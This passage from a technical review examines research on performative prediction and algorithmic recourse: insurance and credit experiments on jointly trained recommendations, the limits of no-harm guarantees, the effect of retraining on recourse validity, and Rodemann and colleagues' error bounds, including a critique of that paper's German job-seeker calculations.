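The zero follows from the assumption that agents refuse bad offers, so it confirms the theorem but is not evidence about people. The other two figures depend heavily on the chosen curve and costs. An agent at x = 0.1 with a typical cost would see an apparent gain of 0.47 from moving to about 0.71, at a cost of 0.41, but the real gain is 0.24. The simulation's costs are just high enough to stop agents near zero from moving even further, which makes errors in the approximation unusually damaging. The percentages show that the problem can be severe, but not how common it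 is in practice.

In two further experiments, the institution chooses its recommendations to make its own predictions more accurate. The method extends repeated risk minimisation, the cycle of deploying, observing and refitting, to train the model and the recommendations together. On synthetic insurance data it works as follows:

1. The insurer trains a first model on 5,000 records, along with a recommendation function that initially proposes no change.
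2. It makes varied, partly random recommendations to a million simulated agents and records who follows them. From these data it trains a second model to predict whether an agent will comply.
3. It deploys the current model and recommendations to 10,000 agents and observes their outcomes.
4. It updates the model and the recommendations together to reduce prediction error, using the compliance model to simulate how agents would respond to new recommendations. It then returns to step 3, for 100 rounds in all.

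Without the compliance model, changing a recommendation would not affect the error calculated from data already collected, so the insurer could not tell which recommendations were better. The update still pairs simulated new features with outcomes observed under the old recommendations, which makes sense only if the recommendations change little between rounds.

For comparison, Vo and colleagues retrained only the model and generated counterfactual explanations with a fixed formula, in which a parameter λ sets how strongly to favour small changes. They also tested both approaches on German credit data, measuring accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found.

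| | Trained together | Fixed, λ = 0.1 | Fixed, λ = 1 | Fixed, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data: normalised error (lower is better) | 0.0002 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Synthetic data: share who comply | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German credit: F1 score (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| German credit: share who comply | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Joint training reduced the error on synthetic data by a factor of at least 35. The improvement on credit data was smaller. Every applicant accepted the fixed recommendations, but with joint training 16% declined theirs because it was not worth following. Those applicants were no worse off for declining, but they got no useful advice.

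The credit experiment simulates borrowers' behavior rather than recording it. Vo and colleagues used a generative model to produce new samples from 1,000 real records, and a logistic regression to simulate whether applicants would repay after changing their features. The experiment also made changes very easy. An applicant would benefit from moving a feature across its entire range if this raised predicted creditworthiness by more than one percentage point, even for features such as credit history and present employment.

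Joint training did not stabilize in a third experiment, where a hospital buys hand X-rays from clinics to improve a model that estimates children's bone age. The training error jumped after each round of interaction. Vo and colleagues attribute this to feedback between the recommendations and the model, and say the feedback becomes harder to control as the number of parameters grows.

### What the no-harm guarantee leaves out

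The comparison between explanations depends partly on how Vo and colleagues assume people behave. They assume that customers who see a simplified model trust it completely and consider every possible change, while those who receive a recommendation consider only the recommended change. But a customer told that one safety device would cut the premium might guess that two would cut it twice as much, and could then lose money. Vo and colleagues reply that experimenting often has drawbacks, for instance when every loan application triggers a credit check. They also discuss people who sometimes try other actions, but prove no guarantee for this case.

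Customers also have to judge their own costs correctly. Someone who underestimates the cost of a change may accept a bad offer even when the stated premium is accurate. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), a study with 362 participants, acceptance of recommended changes did not correlate with their size. Willingness to act was highest for the smallest change and otherwise constant. These results cast doubt on the distance-based cost functions used in the simulations, although the no-harm theorem allows for any pattern of costs. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) write in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had seriously benchmarked the commonly used cost functions, either computationally or against human judgement.

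Full disclosure also has problems. In a user study reported in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) found that people tend to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one, and that these errors grow when there are more features or the weights are less even. A specific recommendation spares people from having to judge each feature's importance, but it has to suit them. According to research summarised in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactual explanations more actionable than lists of important features, but a counterfactual that does not fit a person's needs may be worse than such a list.

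Even if people behave as assumed, the guarantee sets only a minimum. Suppose a safer car would leave a customer 10 units better off and a driving course would leave them 1 unit better off. The insurer may recommend the course because that makes its predictions more accurate, and the guarantee still holds. This is what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. The insurer could offer several options, and Vo and colleagues show that their results extend to such menus under some technical conditions. But the menu could still leave out the best action.

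The guarantee also measures harm by the prediction, and the customer's utility does not include the real outcome. A device that lowers the premium without making the driver any safer counts as non-harmful if it costs less than it saves, so the definition permits gaming. Vo and colleagues chose this weaker standard deliberately, because recommending real improvement requires causal knowledge that an institution may not have.

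### When retraining invalidates the advice

If many people game the model, however, their data will change what it learns next. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study whether advice still works after the institution retrains its model on data from people who followed it. In their example, a company tells rejected engineers either to earn a master's degree, which teaches skills, or to increase their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub activity mostly results from skill, but applicants can fake it with tools that post automatically. Once enough of them do, the retrained model gives it less weight and rejects people who did what the company advised.

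König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the best retrained model also accepts everyone whom the original model would accept after they follow the advice, whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed it. They prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can fail this test only if it tells people to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, or if who gets advice and what it recommends depend on such an effect.

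Even advice to earn a degree can fail for the latter reason. In one constructed example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, just enough for the company to accept them all. Among applicants without a degree, the company can tell from GitHub activity exactly who is qualified, and it rejects everyone who isn't. If the rejected applicants then earn degrees, only 18% become qualified. When they make up a fifth of the data on degree holders, the qualified share falls to about 48%, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree. König and colleagues show that advice to change only causes remains valid under further assumptions, such as linear relationships with additive noise.

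They also tested this on a model fitted to the student data that Harris and colleagues used, assuming that changing an effect took less effort than changing a cause. After retraining, the acceptance rate of students who had followed counterfactual explanations fell by 81 percentage points. The rate did not fall for students who had followed improvement-focused recourse, which recommends the easiest change likely to make a person qualified. In one of the five synthetic settings, the drop for counterfactual explanations was only one percentage point.

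Vo and colleagues' guarantee does not generally hold after retraining, because it requires the same model to make the offer and the final prediction. Suppose a customer accepts a premium cut of 3 for a change that costs 2, and the insurer retrains the model before the customer reapplies. If the new model cuts the premium by only 1 for that change, the customer loses 1, as with the misleading explanation, because the old model is now an inaccurate approximation of the new one. The customer avoids a loss only if the saving under the new model still covers the cost, or if the insurer honours the original quote.

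A performatively stable model would also solve the problem, since retraining would leave it and its offers unchanged. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for such models by combining repeated risk minimisation with a known causal graph, which shows how a change in one feature affects the others and the real outcome. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee of convergence for weak responses also holds here. On partly synthetic loan data, the method failed to converge when responses were strong, but on credit data from Taiwan it converged at every strength they tried. The guarantee covered only responses more than a billion times weaker than the strongest in these experiments, so a lender would have to test whether its own model converges.

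## Learning from data the model has changed, 2026

An institution often tries a model on some people before using it on everyone. If those people react, the data for the next model reflect what the institution did to them as well as what they were like before. Convergence theorems such as Perdomo and colleagues' show whether retraining will stabilize, but not whether a model fitted to people it has already affected will work for anyone else. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar, Bailie and Muandet address that question in *Performative Learning Theory*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

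One example from Rodemann and colleagues is a job centre that predicts which clients will stay unemployed and sends those at highest risk to training. Suppose 60% of clients without a school diploma would stay unemployed without training. The centre trains half of them and everyone it trains finds work, so only 30% stay unemployed. A model refitted to these data predicts 30%, but in a region without the training the true figure is still 60%. If the centre trained all of them, the refitted model would predict 0% and be further off. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing data and learning from them.

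### Who reacts, and what the theory assumes

In this example, only the sample reacts. If the employment agency then uses the model nationwide, the population reacts too, and the model has to predict outcomes that depend on its own use. Rodemann and colleagues prove bounds for both situations. They also bound the total error when the agency keeps retraining after the nationwide launch, and this bound grows by the same amount in each round.

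The results rest on three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, so there is one clear best model for any dataset.
- The loss and its slope do not change abruptly when the data or the model change slightly.
- The transition map has limited sensitivity. The next data distribution moves by at most ε times the change in the previous distribution plus ε times the change in the model.

Unlike the original framework, this version allows for effects of the past, so it can cover borrowers with old debts. Rodemann and colleagues assume nothing else about how people react, which makes their bounds looser.

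### Three sources of error

Excess risk is a model's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any model in its class could reach on the same data. For the case where only the sample reacts, Theorem 3.7 gives an upper bound on the excess risk that holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The bound is the sum of three terms:

| Source of error | Term in the bound |
|---|---|
| Sampling | L · (log(C_a/δ) / (C_b n))^(1/ν) |
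| Performative shift | L · L_a · S · (m/n)^(1/p) · D |
| Richness of the model class | (2FL/√n) · (12C + √(2 ln(1/δ))) |

In all three, n is the number of people in the sample and L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

The sampling term accounts for the possibility that the sample differed from the population before anyone reacted. C_a and C_b are constants, and ν depends on the dimension of the data. When ν is 4, halving this term requires 16 times as many people.

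The richness term reflects the risk that a flexible class of models will fit chance patterns in the sample. C measures how many clearly different models the class contains, and F is the largest value a prediction can take. The richness term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The performative term depends on m, the largest number of people whose data change in any round. The share m/n is the performative response rate. D is the greatest possible distance between two data points, so the sample can shift by at most (m/n)^(1/p) · D in one round. The exponent p determines how heavily the distance measure counts long moves. When p = 2, the formula uses the square root of the response rate, so a rate of 3% becomes about 17%. L_a is the furthest the best-fitting model can move when the data move by one unit.

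S adds up the rounds. If the data shift by one unit, the refitted model moves by at most L_a units. People respond to both changes, so the next shift is at most ε(1 + L_a) units. Each round's limit is the previous one multiplied by this number, and S is their sum:

| ε(1 + L_a) | After 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
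| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 13.2 |

Below 1, the sum levels off, here at 2. Above 1, it grows exponentially, but only because of the method of proof. At most m people change in any round, so no round can shift the sample by more than the first round's limit. Five rounds can shift it by at most five times that limit, rather than the 13.2 times given by the sum.

More data cannot remove the performative term if a fixed share of people reacts. With a response rate of 3%, the term is the same for a thousand people as for a million. In the job centre's case, a larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the 30% who stay unemployed after the training, but it would not reveal that 60% would stay unemployed without it. The term vanishes only if the number of people who react grows more slowly than the sample.

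### When the sample and the population react in opposite ways

Rodemann and colleagues also bound the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on the population and its loss on the sample, when both react to the model's predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample fulfil the predictions and the rest of the population defies them. Suppose clients in a trial city become discouraged when the model labels them high-risk, and stay unemployed as predicted, while the same label spurs people elsewhere to find work. The model would look excellent in the trial but predict badly elsewhere.

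If R is the furthest either distribution can shift, the population's reaction can raise the loss by up to L · R, and the sample's reaction can lower it by as much. The bound therefore contains the term 2LR, along with terms for sampling and the richness of the model class.

The paper's sensitivity condition rules out this worst case for large random samples. Under that condition, if two groups face the same model, their data after reacting can differ by at most ε times the difference beforehand. A random sample resembles the population more closely as it grows, so the two must also react increasingly alike. Opposite reactions are plausible when the sample comes from one region or consists of early users. In Rodemann and colleagues' example, drivers in San Francisco trust a navigation app while drivers in the wider Bay Area do the opposite. But the bounds assume a random sample, which excludes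 samples like these.

### Keeping the first model

According to Corollary 3.11, institutions should keep the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, because the bound grows with each round of retraining. They should still collect data from later rounds, but use it to estimate how many people in the population will react.

The advice to keep the first model is based on comparing upper bounds on error, and a model with a higher bound can still have a lower error. For example, if the agency offers the same training nationwide, 30% of the group will stay unemployed there too, so the refitted model will be right and the first model, which predicts 60%, will be wrong. Retraining also helps in Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, where the first fitted model has an excess risk of about 0.0006 once deployed and the stable model has none. The advice is safest when the population will not react,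 or when the institution has no idea how it will react.

For the second piece of advice, Rodemann and colleagues treat the response rate in the sample as an estimate of the rate in the population. If a share r of n people react, Lemma 3.9 gives a 95% upper limit of

r + 1.645 · √(r(1 − r)/n)

If 6 of 200 people react, the rate is 3% and the upper limit is 5.0%. After five rounds at the same rate, the corollary uses 1,000 observations, and the limit falls to 3.9%. This calculation treats the rounds as independent, although they involve the same 200 people. Someone who reacted once may well react again, so five rounds probably provide less information than 1,000 separate people would. The estimate covers only how many people will react, not in which direction.

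### The German job-seeker study

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with a 2% sample of German labour market records from 1975 to 2017. They selected 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 and used logistic regression to predict who would remain unemployed. Over the first 14 days, 1,816 of these people, or 3.02%, had at least one change in their records. By Lemma 3.9, the 95% upper limit for the population is about 3.13%.

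The paper reports that, with 95% confidence, the refitted model's loss on the population exceeds its loss on the sample by at most 0.3. Of this, about 0.02 comes from sampling and 0.29 from reactions. In the June 2026 version, however, the calculation in the appendix does not match the proof:

- **Sampling term.** The proof uses the exponent 1/ν, and the study sets ν to 4. The appendix takes a square root instead of a fourth root, which gives 0.02 where the proof gives 0.20.
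- **Performative term.** The proof multiplies this term by L, which the appendix omits from its formula. With the study's values, L · √(m/n) · D is 2.24 × 0.174 × 2.24, or 0.87. The appendix arrives at a third of that.

With both corrections, the bound is about 1.1. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance always has a loss of 0.69, so the bound gives the job centre almost no information.

Even 1.1 may be too low. In the proof, L must limit how much the loss changes when a person's data change, but the appendix derives its value of 2.24 from changes in the model's parameters. In logistic regression, the required L depends on the size of the model's coefficients, each of which can be as large as 1,000 in the study.

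A second illustration uses data on 41,585 people and simulates policies that send those with the highest predicted risk to training, with the share trained ranging from 1% to 50%. Rodemann and colleagues assume that the training always works and calculate how the bound changes with the share trained. With the values in the appendix, the performative term alone is 5.6 when 1% are trained and 39.6 when 50% are. The loss on a single prediction cannot exceed about 5.3 under the same settings, so the bound is uninformative for all of these policies. The bound rises with the share trained because its formula includes that share, so the rise is not evidence that actual errors increase.

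The researchers present the study only as an illustration, since applying the bounds properly would require records of past predictions. Without such records, they used changes in people's data as a substitute for reactions to a model. Some of the 1,816 people would have changed anyway, for instance by finding a job on their own. The count also depends on how the researchers coded the data. They grouped age and time unemployed into broad bands, so small changes in either did not count.

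Requiring a strongly convex loss again excludes most neural networks. Rodemann and colleagues concede that the requirement is restrictive, but argue that an institution can check its own loss function, whereas it can only estimate how people will react. They suggest that later work could drop the requirement by making stronger assumptions about how people react.

### When more data do help

The colleges in Vo and colleagues' paper learned from applicants' reactions because they controlled how their rules varied and had a model of how applicants respond. Other work also reaches more hopeful conclusions than Rodemann and colleagues do, by giving the institution more information about how people react.

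Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, assume that the institution knows the form of the reaction. In their main setting, a yes-or-no prediction changes the probability of the outcome by a known linear rule. Suppose that predicting heavy traffic on a road halves the chance of heavy traffic, while predicting a clear road cuts the chance of a clear road by a fifth. A road that would otherwise be busy 60% of the time is busy 30% of the time after a prediction of heavy traffic and 68% after a prediction of a clear road. Either prediction is usually wrong, but "clear" is wrong slightly less often, at 68% against 70%.

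An institution that knows the rule can estimate these error rates for every classifier from data it collected before deployment and choose the best. Kirev and colleagues prove that any class of classifiers learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable under such a rule. With enough data, the excess risk gets as close to zero as desired, even if everybody reacts. They extend the result to rules the institution knows only approximately, but show that learning is impossible if the reaction can be arbitrary.

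In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) have the institution draw a new random sample from the changed population after every deployment. Each sample reflects the population's own reaction, so they do not require a known rule. They compare the model after a given number of rounds with the one the institution would have reached by retraining on the whole population each time. In large samples, the difference approximately follows a normal distribution and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Rodemann and colleagues leave the corresponding question for samples of limited size to future work.

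In *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (November 2026), Gao, Wen and colleagues extended this approach and showed how misleading ordinary confidence intervals can be. They simulated a lender whose predictions change who applies for loans. When this feedback was strong, a standard 95% interval from a single fit contained the stable model only 4.43% of the time. Retraining for 20 rounds helped, but intervals that ignored errors carried over from earlier rounds contained the model they were meant to estimate only 88.8% of the time. Accounting for those errors raised the figure to 94.7%.

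Gao and colleagues also tested a system that learns which questions a language model should answer in a fast mode and which in a slow one. The system's choices determine which answers it can learn from. In this test, the inherited errors made little difference, but an interval from a single fit again contained the stable model far too rarely. Gao and colleagues do not discuss *Performative Learning Theory* in their review of related work.

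### Accurate predictions that explain nothing

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however people react. "Accurately" here means that the forecasts are calibrated, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The result therefore need not contradict the trade-off between changing data and learning from them. The forecasts can also be calibrated separately for many groups of people.

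The method predicts the outcome for one new person at a time, observes it, and corrects later predictions for any bias so far. The final predictor picks one of the earlier prediction rules at random for each new person. Its calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Randomising removes the need for the continuity that Grunberg and Modigliani assumed.

Perdomo can guarantee this because every observation is a fresh draw from the population on which the final predictor will be used. Predictions may affect outcomes but not people's features, and the effect depends only on a person's features and the prediction they receive. Reactions during learning therefore reliably indicate later ones. In Rodemann and colleagues' example, a job centre learns from clients who have already received job training and may then apply the model where nobody gets training. The job centre also needs a model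 with low loss, which calibration does not ensure.

Perdomo shows how large the difference can be with an example in which an event's probability is always one percentage point away from the forecast. It is one point higher if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a value just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, since the event happens about half the time. But these forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their expected squared error of about 0.25 is the worst possible in this example. Always forecasting 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time and reduce the error to 0.01. The forecaster would be slightly less well calibrated, but the forecasts would have made the event easy to predict.
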